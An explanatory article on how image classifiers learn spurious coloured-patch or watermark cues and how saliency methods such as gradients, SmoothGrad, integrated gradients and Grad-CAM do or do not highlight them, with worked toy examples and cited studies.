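# Saliency maps and the coloured patch: when an attribution map highlights a planted cue instead of the object

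## What happens when a saliency map highlights a coloured patch?

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to the decision of an image classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. Engineers and researchers use these maps to check whether a classifier responds to the object in a photograph or to something incidental, such as the background or a logo. A coloured patch is convenient for testing these maps because the experimenter who adds it knows exactly where it is and which categories it accompanies, so she can compare the map with what she knows about the classifier.

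### A constructed case

Suppose an engineer wants a program to tell dogs from cats. She has 10,000 photographs, half of each animal. Through some accident of collection, 95 per cent of the dog photographs and none of the cat photographs have a small orange square in the lower left corner. She trains a classifier on most of the photographs and tests it on the rest, where it names the right animal about 97 per cent of the time. Then she makes a saliency map for one of the dogs. The map is bright in the corner with the square and dark over the dog's head and body.

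The classifier is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units with adjustable weights. It takes an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and outputs one number for each class, called the classifier score or logit. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and a further step can turn the scores into probabilities. During training, a program feeds the network photographs with their correct labels and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the score of the correct class rises relative to the other. The network receives pixels and labels but no description of what makes an animal a dog.

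The orange square is a patch, a small coloured region that is not part of the object. (Text or logos laid over an image are called tags or watermarks, and they raise the same problem.) Its link with the label "dog" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but has no bearing on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which exists only when the trained classifier bases its decisions on the spuriously correlated feature. The engineer's photographs therefore contain a spurious correlation whether or not the network has learned a shortcut.

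Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as water birds mostly appearing in front of water. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on every picture of a water bird and none of a land bird. The orange square is of this second kind, as are the real coloured patches in some photographs of skin lesions. What counts as spurious depends on the task, however, since someone classifying habitats would need the water and could be distracted by the bird.

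### Why test accuracy does not reveal the patch

Before training, engineers usually split their photographs at random into a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a test set, which they hold back to test it on new images. The random split makes the two sets alike, which is normally desirable. In the dog-and-cat case, it means that 95 per cent of the dogs in the test set also have the square.

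A rule could ignore the animals and answer "dog" when there is a square and "cat" when there is none. On the engineer's test set, it would get every cat and 95 per cent of the dogs right, for an accuracy of 97.5 per cent. A classifier that recognised the animals themselves and erred on one photograph in forty would have the same accuracy. More test photographs from the same source would not distinguish the two, since they would only measure that accuracy more precisely. The two would perform differently on photographs without squares, where the square rule would call every animal a cat and be right half the time. If someone removed the squares from the dogs and put them on 95 per cent of the cats, the square rule's accuracy would fall to 2.5 per cent.

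The same thing happens with trained networks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could be used to classify these pictures, and test pictures arranged the same way, correctly: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. The network did very well on test pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the experimenters broke the link between position and class, which showed that it had learned to use position.

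Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a December 2022 interactive essay by Astrid Bertrand, Adam Pearce and Nithum Thain, closely parallels the dog-and-cat case. It presents two cat-and-dog classifiers with similar results on a 50-image test set. On a second set of images, one of them labels almost every image a dog. That classifier was trained on data in which every cat photograph had a watermark in the corner, and the cat photographs in the first test set had the watermark too.

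Ordinary testing can even favour the classifier with the shortcut if the test images share the training set's pattern. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs in one training set, and on half of each in another. They scored the networks by the chance that a random dog photograph ranks as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. On test images with the 80/20 pattern, the networks trained on that pattern scored 0.92 and those trained on the balanced set scored 0.89. On balanced test images, the networks trained on the 80/20 pattern scored only 0.79, while the others still scored 0.89.

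### What a saliency map adds

If accuracy cannot separate the two rules, the engineer needs evidence about which parts of the image the decision depends on. An attribution method gives every input pixel a number for its importance to one output of a model, and a saliency map, which many papers call a heatmap, is the picture made from those numbers. The simplest method to imagine is occlusion, which covers one small area of the photograph with a black box, runs the classifier again, records how far the prediction moves, and repeats this for every other area. In Google PAIR's example, covering the bottom left corner of a cat photograph changes the answer of the classifier trained on watermarks, so that corner appears bright on the map. Occlusion is slow because every position of the box requires another run. Most saliency maps instead use gradients, which estimate for all pixels at once how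 the model's output would respond to a tiny change in each.

Each map covers one image, one classifier and one score. It shows where the important pixels are, but the viewer has to work out what they have in common. This is easier with a patch, because it sits in one place. Google PAIR also shows a classifier that relies on the colour of the animal. Its maps highlight the face and body, much as we would hope to see from a classifier that recognised animals properly, so a viewer would see nothing wrong.

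### The horse and the source tag

A well-known real example concerns horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with twenty classes of object. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that condenses statistics about many small regions of an image into a single list of numbers, and applied a simple linear rule to that list. The other was a deep neural network that the group adapted to the PASCAL classes after it had been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

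Over all twenty classes, the network had a mean average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks photographs that contain an object above those that do not) of about 72 per cent, against 60 for the Fisher vector classifier. On horses they were almost level, with the network at 81.60 per cent and the Fisher vector classifier at 80.45. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had asked whether a good test result shows that a classifier has learned meaningful features in *Analyzing Classifiers*, an earlier paper by much the same group on the same two classifiers. For boats, where the gap was less than seven points, their maps highlighted the boat for the network and the water beneath it for the Fisher vector classifier.

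The horse maps differed even more. Lapuschkin and colleagues made them with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the score backwards through the classifier and divides it among the pixels. The network's map was bright over the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was bright mostly in the lower left corner of the photograph, over a source tag, a small copyright mark. The group then searched the collection and found that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such tags, which researchers had not noticed in years of using the benchmark.

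The group also cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier then no longer recognised a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When the group pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse".

The group concluded that the classifier had become a "Clever Hans", after the horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the faces of the people who questioned him. They also concluded that maps of this kind can reveal such behaviour when test results do not. The first conclusion is better supported, because the edits changed only the tag and the classifier's answer changed with it, although the paper shows this for only a few pictures and gives no rate for the whole test set. The second conclusion also requires that the corner was bright because the classifier relied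 on the tag. Clark and colleagues dispute this, having found that maps highlight watermarks even for networks trained without them.

A classifier that uses a patch can also use other features, and this one had learned more than the tag. Four in five horse photographs had no tag, yet the classifier still ranked horses well. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted its maps into clusters, they found some that centred on the tag, one on the horse and rider, and one on the wooden hurdles of show-jumping.

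### Four possible outcomes

The horse study combines the questions of whether the classifier uses the patch and whether the map highlights it. Either answer can be yes or no regardless of the other, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The map highlights the patch | The map does not highlight the patch |
|---|---|---|
| **The classifier uses the patch** | Hit | Miss |
| **The classifier does not use the patch** | False alarm | Correct silence |

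The source tag illustrates two of these. The Fisher vector classifier used the tag and its map highlighted it, which is a hit. The neural network's answer did not depend on the tag and its map did not highlight it, which is a correct silence.

In a hit, the map correctly reveals a failure in the classifier, which has learned something other than the task. If an orange square decided the answer, a map that outlined the dog would be misleading, and an accurate map is bright on the square and dark on the dog. That map looks poor to anyone who expects a good one to outline the animal.

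In a miss, the classifier still relies on the square, but the map doesn't show it. The engineer sees the dog's head highlighted, is reassured, and deploys a classifier that will label most dogs without squares as cats. Google PAIR's essay offers a probable example. In one version of the experiment, only half of the cat photographs in the training data had watermarks. The resulting classifier labelled many cats without watermarks as dogs, probably because the watermark was missing, yet very few of the maps highlighted the empty corner. The essay also allows that the classifier may not have learned cats well enough, so some of these maps may not be misses.

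In a false alarm, only the map is at fault. The classifier recognises dogs by their faces and fur and would give the same answer with or without the square, but the map highlights the square anyway. An engineer who trusts the map may discard a working classifier, or spend weeks collecting new photographs to fix a fault the classifier does not have.

Both the rows and the columns need a cut-off, because reliance and brightness come in degrees. Removing a patch may lower the score for "dog" slightly without changing the prediction, and a patch may be brighter than the background but dimmer than the animal's eyes. Google PAIR measures brightness by taking the top 0.5 per cent of values in the map and counting how many fall inside a rectangle around the watermark. A different percentage could move a borderline map from one column to the other, so an experiment has to fix its cut-offs to define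 "hit" and "miss".

The map alone shows the engineer whether the patch is highlighted (the column), but not whether the classifier relies on it (the row). Her bright corner could be a hit or a false alarm, and a dark corner could have been a miss or a correct silence. To find the row, she has to remove the square from some photographs, add it to others, and see whether the classifier's answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse and the sports car.

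## Why does a classifier learn the patch instead of the animal?

A classifier learns the patch because using it lowers the loss, the number that training tries to minimise. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, averaged over the training photographs. A photograph adds almost nothing to the loss if the classifier is confident and right, and a lot if it is confident and wrong, regardless of how the classifier reached its answer.

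### What the training objective rewards

In the engineer's photographs no cat had a patch, so every animal with a patch was a dog. Now suppose a less extreme collection, in which dogs and cats are equally common and the patch appears with 95 per cent of the dogs and 5 per cent of the cats. Some photographs are blurred or show little more than a tail, so a classifier that uses only the animal can be right only nine times in ten. Suppose also that the two cues are independent within each class, so that a dog with a patch is as easy to recognise from its appearance as a dog without one.

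A patch is then 19 times as likely on a dog as on a cat (95 to 5), and a dog-like appearance is nine times as likely on a dog as on a cat (90 to 10). Because the cues are independent, we can multiply these odds. If a photograph has a patch but the animal looks like a cat, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of a dog, a probability of 19/28, or 68 per cent, so the best possible classifier calls the animal a dog.

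| Photograph | Odds, dog to cat | Probability of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, looks like a dog | 171 to 1 | 99.4% |
| Patch, looks like a cat | 19 to 9 | 68% |
| No patch, looks like a dog | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| No patch, looks like a cat | 1 to 171 | 0.6% |

In every row, the patch indicates the more probable answer. The best classifier therefore always follows the patch, and the animal affects only its confidence. It is right 95 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for a classifier that ignores the patch. The loss gives the same ranking. The average loss per photograph is 0.69 for guessing, 0.33 for using the animal alone, 0.20 for using the patch alone, and 0.12 for using both. On new photographs without patches, the classifier that uses both would call every dog a cat.

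These results depend on how easy the animals are to tell apart. If the animal alone allowed 98 per cent accuracy (odds of 49 to 1), the cat-like animal with the patch would have only a 28 per cent chance of being a dog. The best classifier would label it a cat, though less confidently than without the patch. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* includes this among the general reasons for shortcuts, noting that models tend to learn them when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

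In a well-known experiment, networks relied mostly on the cue that best predicted the training labels. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in Colored MNIST, where each digit is red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80 per cent of one part of the training images and 90 per cent of the other. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict at most 75 per cent of them. In the test images the colour agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 91.1 per cent in training to 23.7. Because colour was the better cue in the training data, a classifier that made the best use of both cues would have followed colour whenever they disagreed, and would have scored 10 per cent on the test.

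### Simplicity bias

If a network relies on the patch more than the best possible classifier would, the excess must come from the network or the way it learns. One possible source is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even where more complicated ones would do as well or better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes using that feature. An orange square that is always in the same corner needs one piece, a threshold on the colour of a few pixels. Dogs face left or right, lie down, and come in black, white and brown, so a boundary that separates them from cats has to be far more complicated. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are usually simple in this sense, and a patch fits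 that hypothesis well.

Their image experiment used 50,000 training images, each joining a handwritten digit to a photograph. Images in one class always had a 0 above a car, and those in the other had a 1 above a truck. Four common network designs all reached 100 per cent accuracy. When the experimenters randomised the digits, the networks' scores no longer separated the classes, but randomising the photographs made no difference. The photographs also contained useful information, since one of the four designs reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on them alone. But the digit already identified the class perfectly, so using the photograph as well could not have improved accuracy on these images.

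In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues found that small networks preferred a simple feature even when it was less reliable than the alternatives. They generated data in which one simple feature predicted the label 95 per cent of the time and each of several complicated features predicted it every time. Networks trained on the complicated features alone reached 100 per cent accuracy on test data. Networks trained with the simple feature present reached only about 95 per cent, and randomising that feature reduced their accuracy to 50 per cent. A search over training settings did not change this preference.

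It is less certain how far this applies to photographs of real dogs, where nobody can count the pieces in the decision boundary. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the earlier evidence comes from partly artificial data sets because the field lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) compares trained networks with the best possible classifier. It separates a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one artificial dataset, the core feature was right 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. When tested on every combination of the two features, the trained networks followed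 the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. The excess grew as the networks became deeper, while networks without a nonlinear step between layers showed little of it. On photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, networks were also far more sensitive to the background than its predictivity justified.

### Gradient starvation

After simplicity bias leads a network to one rule first, gradient starvation slows its learning of other features. With cross-entropy, each photograph pulls on the weights in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the right class. At the start *p* is about 0.5, so the pull is also about 0.5. Suppose the classifier then learns the patch and gives a probability of 95 per cent to whichever class it indicates. The pull drops to 0.05 on the 95 per cent of photographs where the patch is right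 and rises to 0.95 on the rest. The average pull is now 0.095, less than a fifth of its starting value, and the classifier has to learn about the animals from this weaker pull. If the patch were never wrong, *p` would keep rising towards 1 and the pull would fade to almost nothing.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named the effect in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a simplified network and a class with two features, one present in every example and the other in only a tenth of them. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so either is enough to identify it. Yet if training stops once the network's confidence reaches 99.99 per cent on examples with the common feature, its confidence on an example with only the rare feature will be at most 72 per cent.

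They also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs, after brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. The network classified all the altered test photographs correctly, but only 43.2 per cent of the originals, which is worse than guessing. The whiskers and ears were still in the training pictures, but the network had not learned to classify by them. However, this experiment cannot distinguish gradient starvation from simplicity bias, because overall brightness is about as simple as a visual cue can be.

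Pezeshki and colleagues came closer to isolating the mechanism by adding a penalty on large scores. The penalty stops *p*, the predicted probability of the correct label, from approaching 1, which preserves some of the gradient. Accuracy on the Colored MNIST test rose from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent, although they chose the penalty's strength with access to the test conditions.

More recent work suggests that confidence is only part of the explanation. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation to very wide networks that splits what they learn into components learned at different speeds. After training time *t*, the fraction of a component's error that remains is e^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the training step size and λ (the component's eigenvalue) depends on the data and the network. When one component has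 lost 90 per cent of its error, another with a λ one-tenth as large has lost only 21 per cent.

Lim and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They put a patch of three by three pixels in the corner of 95 per cent of the images in one class and 5 per cent in the other, the same proportions as in the dog-and-cat example. The fast components concentrated on the patch. They showed this with gradient-based saliency maps, whose reliability is in question, so the mathematics is the stronger part of the argument. They also show that in linear networks a shortcut can still dominate after training under a penalty like the one Pezeshki and colleagues used.

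### What changes the degree of reliance

The best-documented factor is how often the cue accompanies the class. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained the same network on land birds and water birds, varying the share of each class that appeared on the "wrong" background while keeping the number of training photographs constant. The table gives the network's accuracy on test birds with the wrong background.

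| Wrong backgrounds in training | Land birds on water | Water birds on land |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 98% | 84% |
| 25% | 95% | 74% |
| 5% | 78% | 46% |
| 0% | 34% | 22% |

The network classified between a fifth and a third of the birds in the bottom row correctly. It would have got almost none right if it had learned only the background, so starvation appears to have been incomplete. However, the network was pretrained on ImageNet, so some of its knowledge of birds may date from before the shortcut was available.

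The size of a cue also affects how much a classifier relies on it. Hermann and colleagues made images with a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colour of each shape predicted the label. When the two were equally predictive, the network relied more on the circle as the circle's relative size grew. At a size ratio of four, it relied on the circle more than the best classifier would, even when the circle was the less predictive of the two. A small patch in a corner is therefore at a disadvantage against a large animal, so it must be a simple and reliable cue for the classifier to learn it instead.

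The evidence on the effect of a patch's contrast is indirect, because neither of the following results comes from fading a patch by degrees. Hermann and colleagues found that removing the colour from the backgrounds of bird photographs improved recognition of birds whose background pointed to the wrong class. They also derived a rule for a simplified wide network: the cue with the larger product of signal strength and separation between the classes has more influence. By this rule, a cue that is right 85 per cent of the time has more influence than one that is right 90 per cent of the time once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong. The rule predicts which cue the network will favour, but gives little indication of how strongly.

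There is even less evidence on the effect of position, because none of these experiments tested the same patch in both fixed and varying positions. The circles and squares appeared at random places, so a network can learn a cue that has no fixed location. Most image networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so an orange square whose position varies should be only a little harder to detect than one that stays in the same place.

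Pretraining on ImageNet does not prevent a network from relying on the patch. Le and colleagues adapted five pretrained networks to photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appeared beside almost half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. When they inserted patches into test photographs of malignant lesions, the networks recognised between 12 and 42 per cent of the lesions as malignant. One network recognised 57 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch and 37 per cent with one. The study included no networks trained from scratch, so it does not show whether pretraining reduces this reliance.

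### Why a few counterexamples may not be enough

In the dog-and-cat example, the best classifier follows the patch despite exceptions such as unpatched dogs. Even with those exceptions, the patch indicates the correct class 95 per cent of the time, which is more often than the visible animal does. If a quarter of each class broke the pattern, the patch would give odds of only 3 to 1, and the best classifier would follow the animal when the two cues conflicted, although the patch would still shift the probabilities. The patch is uninformative only when it is equally common in both classes.

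A network can also get the exceptions right without learning about animals. The example's 10,000 photographs include 250 unpatched dogs and 250 patched cats, and a large network can memorise these individually by details such as a particular sofa or a scratch on the lens. Their loss then falls and they influence the weights less, but the network gets no better at classifying new photographs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives this as the reason why a few exceptions do not prevent a shortcut. Results from two of the earlier experiments are consistent with this explanation. In the second experiment of Shah and colleagues, the networks got 98 per cent or more of the training examples right but only about 95 per cent of the test examples. On Colored MNIST, training accuracy was 91.1 per cent, which is higher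 than a network could have reached using only colour and shape.

Lim and colleagues offer a further reason that does not involve memorising. In the simplest case of their linear theory, where the groups of images lie in unrelated directions, a group's influence on the trained network is π*m*/(*v* + π*m*²). Here π is the group's share of the data, *m* the size of its average image, and *v* the average variation within groups. In the example, patched dogs make up 47.5 per cent of the data and unpatched dogs 2.5 per cent. With *m* and *v* both equal to 1, the patched dogs have 13 times the influence of the unpatched ones. If *v* were 0.01 instead, they would have about 1.4 times as much. Photographs of dogs vary a great deal, and high variation reduces a small group's relative influence.

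A classifier can still learn to rely on a cue when the training set contains many exceptions. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in 162,000 celebrity portraits, of which 1,387 showed blond men. The network classified 94.6 per cent of the test portraits correctly overall, but only 40.4 per cent of those of blond men.

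## How does a gradient-based map come to highlight the patch?

Gradient-based methods all start from how the score responds to tiny changes in the pixels, but they do not all estimate the same quantity. A toy model with two inputs is enough to show the differences:

score = 1*a* + 4*p*

Here *a* is how dog-like the photograph looks, *p* is the strength of the patch, and the score is for "dog". The engineer's photograph has *a* = 0.8 and *p* = 1, so its score is 4.8. Without the patch, the score would be 0.8. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs instead of two, but the formulas are the same.

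### The plain gradient

The gradient of the score is a list of slopes, one for each input. A slope is the change in the score per unit of change in that input, for a very small change with the other inputs held fixed:

*M*ᵢ = ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

where *S* is the score and *x*ᵢ is input number *i*. In the toy model the slopes are simply the weights, so the gradient is (1, 4) and the patch gets four times the value of the animal.

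In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) drew saliency maps from the gradients of a deep network trained on ImageNet. They started from a linear model like this one, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a given photograph its score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights. These weights may differ between photographs.

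A program finds these slopes by backpropagation, which is also used to adjust the weights in training. The network first computes the score from the pixels, layer by layer. The program then works backwards from the score, multiplying the slopes of the steps along each route between a pixel and the score, and adding the products for all the routes. Most units along these routes are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not, so only active units pass anything back. If an active unit responds to orange in the corner and later layers give that unit a weight of 4, the 4 becomes a factor in the slopes for the corner pixels.

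A map shows a value for each pixel, which makes a small patch stand out even more. Suppose that *p* is the average of a measurement over the 400 pixels of a 20-by-20 patch, and *a* is a similar average over the 20,000 pixels of the dog. If *p* has a weight of 4 and *a* has a weight of 1, each patch pixel has a slope of 4/400, or 0.01, and each dog pixel has a slope of 1/20,000, or 0.00005. The patch pixels are therefore 200 times as bright, although the patch as a whole has only four times the weight. To compare the influence of two regions, the engineer should add up the values in each region instead of comparing their brightest points.

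### Sensitivity and contribution

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the input itself:

*R*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

For the engineer's photograph this gives (0.8, 4). The two values add up to the score, 4.8, and the patch accounts for 83 per cent of it. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. It also shows that layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse maps, gives the same result in its basic form for networks built from ReLUs.

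Removing the patch sets *p* = 0. The gradient is still (1, 4), so its map still marks the corner, even though the corner is now empty. Gradient times input is (0.8, 0), which assigns the corner zero.

Both answers are correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity and gradient times input measures contribution. The score would rise steeply if a patch began to appear in the corner, but an absent patch adds nothing to the current score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues call sensitivity local attribution and contribution global attribution in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and illustrate them with two investments. One returns 1.05 dollars per dollar and the other returns 10. Someone with another dollar to invest should choose the second. But if she has already put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second,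 the first contributes 105,000 dollars to her final capital and the second only 10,000.

An engineer who wants to know why this dog received this score needs the contribution. Sensitivity seems more useful for learning whether a patch could change the answer on another photograph, at least in the toy model, where the slope is the same everywhere and the gradient marks the corner even when it is empty. In a real network, the unit that detects orange may stay inactive until the corner contains a good deal of orange. Its slope is then zero when the corner is empty, so the gradient map shows nothing there. A large contribution also doesn't prove that the patch predicts the class, since a model can use one input to cancel noise in another.

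### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of real networks are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered over regions that look irrelevant. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest that many of these speckles come from slopes that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They tracked one pixel's slopes along a short path from a photograph to a version that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the slopes changed significantly.

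Their remedy is to add random noise to the photograph several times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x* + noiseₖ), for *k* = 1 to *n*

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. SmoothGrad changes nothing in the toy model because the slopes are the same at every point, so their average is again (1, 4), with or without the patch. SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, but over a slightly larger neighbourhood.

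The evidence that SmoothGrad improves maps was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and preferred maps that highlighted the object rather than the background. A map that highlighted a patch in the corner would fail that standard.

When a patch is strongly coloured, some of the noisy copies contain pixel values that no photograph can have. The values in a black patch, or in a colour channel at its maximum, are already at the edge of the permitted range, so about half of the random changes take them outside it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these out-of-range copies as a source of additional noise in the map.

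### Saturation and integrated gradients

The slope at the photograph can be zero even when the patch decides the output. Suppose the output depends on the patch alone:

*f*(*p*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *p*)

As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then saturates, meaning that it stays at 1. At *p* = 2 a small change in the patch has no effect, so the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input (2 × 0). Yet removing the patch would take the output from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad hardly helps. With a σ of 0.4, which is 20 per cent of the range from 0 to 2, only about 0.6 per cent of the noisy copies fall below 1. The slope there is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

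Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to motivate integrated gradients. Their method needs a baseline image *x′*, a reference that stands for the absence of any signal and is often black. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph, averages the slopes along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the input:

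IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x′* + *t*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

For the saturated patch with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so the patch gets 1, which is the whole output. On the linear toy model the slopes do not vary, so integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives (0.8, 4), the same as gradient times input. In practice, a program computes the gradient at a finite number of points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 per cent of the exact value.

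A threshold causes the opposite error. Suppose the patch adds 4 × max(0, *p* − 0.9) to the score, so it has no effect until it is nearly at full strength. At *p* = 1 it adds 0.4, but the slope there is 4, so gradient times input gives the patch 4, ten times what it adds. Integrated gradients gives 0.4, because the slope is zero for the first nine-tenths of the path. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the same error for a single ReLU with a threshold of 10.

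They also describe a kind of saturation that defeats occlusion, which covers one area of the image at a time. Suppose an image has orange squares in two corners, and either is enough to bring the output to its maximum. Covering one square changes nothing because the other remains, and the gradient is zero for both. Integrated gradients from a baseline without either square gives each of them half of the output.

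The values from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This property doesn't guarantee that the total is divided sensibly among the inputs. Suppose a classifier needs both cues, and its score is the smaller of *a* and *p*. With *a* = 0.8 and *p* = 1, the animal's appearance has the smaller value all along the path from (0, 0), so integrated gradients gives it the full 0.8 and the patch nothing, even though removing the patch would reduce the score to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss such a function and note that another method, which averages over the possible orders of adding the inputs, would split the credit equally. They consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

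### How the baseline makes a patch's colour matter

A patch that matches the colours of the baseline image can disappear from the map. Let *p* now stand for the brightness of the corner, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the patch term in the score be 2 − 4*p*. The corner is usually grey, with a brightness of 0.5, which makes the term zero. A black patch makes the term 2 and so raises the score for "dog" by 2.

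Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives this patch (0 − 0) × (−4) = 0, because the patch is the same colour as the baseline. With a grey baseline, the patch gets (0 − 0.5) × (−4) = 2, which is correct. The black baseline is also misleading when the patch is absent, because the ordinary grey corner then gets (0.5 − 0) × (−4) = −2. If the map shows only absolute values, the black baseline makes the corner bright without the patch and dark with it.

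Completeness does not prevent this, because a black image already has the 2 points that the patch would add. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's score is close to zero, which would reveal the problem in this example. They mention random noise as an alternative to black, but add that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

Gradient times input has the same weakness because, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* points out, it implicitly uses a baseline of zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If zero stands for black, the map can never highlight the ball, even if the classifier recognises it correctly. But zero does not always stand for black. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average from their training images, so zero is closer to a medium grey for their network. Differences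 in how engineers prepare the images could therefore make the same patch appear on one network's map but not on another's.

An orange patch only partly avoids this problem. Pure orange has a lot of red, some green and no blue. If the corner is normally white, a network could detect the patch by its lack of blue, and the blue channel would get no credit with a black baseline.

The table compares the value each method gives the patch with the patch's actual effect, which is the change in the output when the usual corner replaces the patch. The usual corner has *p* = 0 in the first three cases and *p* = 0.5 in the last.

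| | Toy model, patch present | Toy model, patch absent | Saturated patch | Black patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual effect** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 0.006 | −4 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, usual corner as baseline | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last row is right in every case because the baseline, which is the same photograph with the usual corner in place of the patch, differs from the original image only in the patch's pixels. By completeness, those pixels must receive the whole difference in score. But the engineer could have found that difference by running the classifier on both images and subtracting. She also has to know where the patch is to make this baseline, so she doesn't need a map to find it.

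### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with a late layer of a convolutional network instead of the pixels. Each convolutional layer records in a grid how strongly each of its small filters responds at each place. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, while the grid still preserves their rough position.

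The method has two steps. It first gives each filter *k* a weight, which is the average slope of the score with respect to that filter's responses *A*ₖ over all *Z* cells of the grid:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ,ᵢⱼ

It then adds up the filters' responses in each cell, multiplied by these weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

*L*ᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ,ᵢⱼ)

To apply Grad-CAM to the toy model, suppose the last layer has a 7 by 7 grid and two filters. One filter responds to the dog with 0.05 in each of 16 cells, so *a* = 0.8 in total. The other responds to the patch with 1 in the corner cell. If the score adds up the dog responses and four times the patch responses, the weights are 1 and 4. The map is then 0.05 in each of the 16 dog cells and 4 in the corner. The patch again accounts for 83 per cent of the total, and removing it drops the corner to zero, so Grad-CAM behaves here like a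 measure of contribution.

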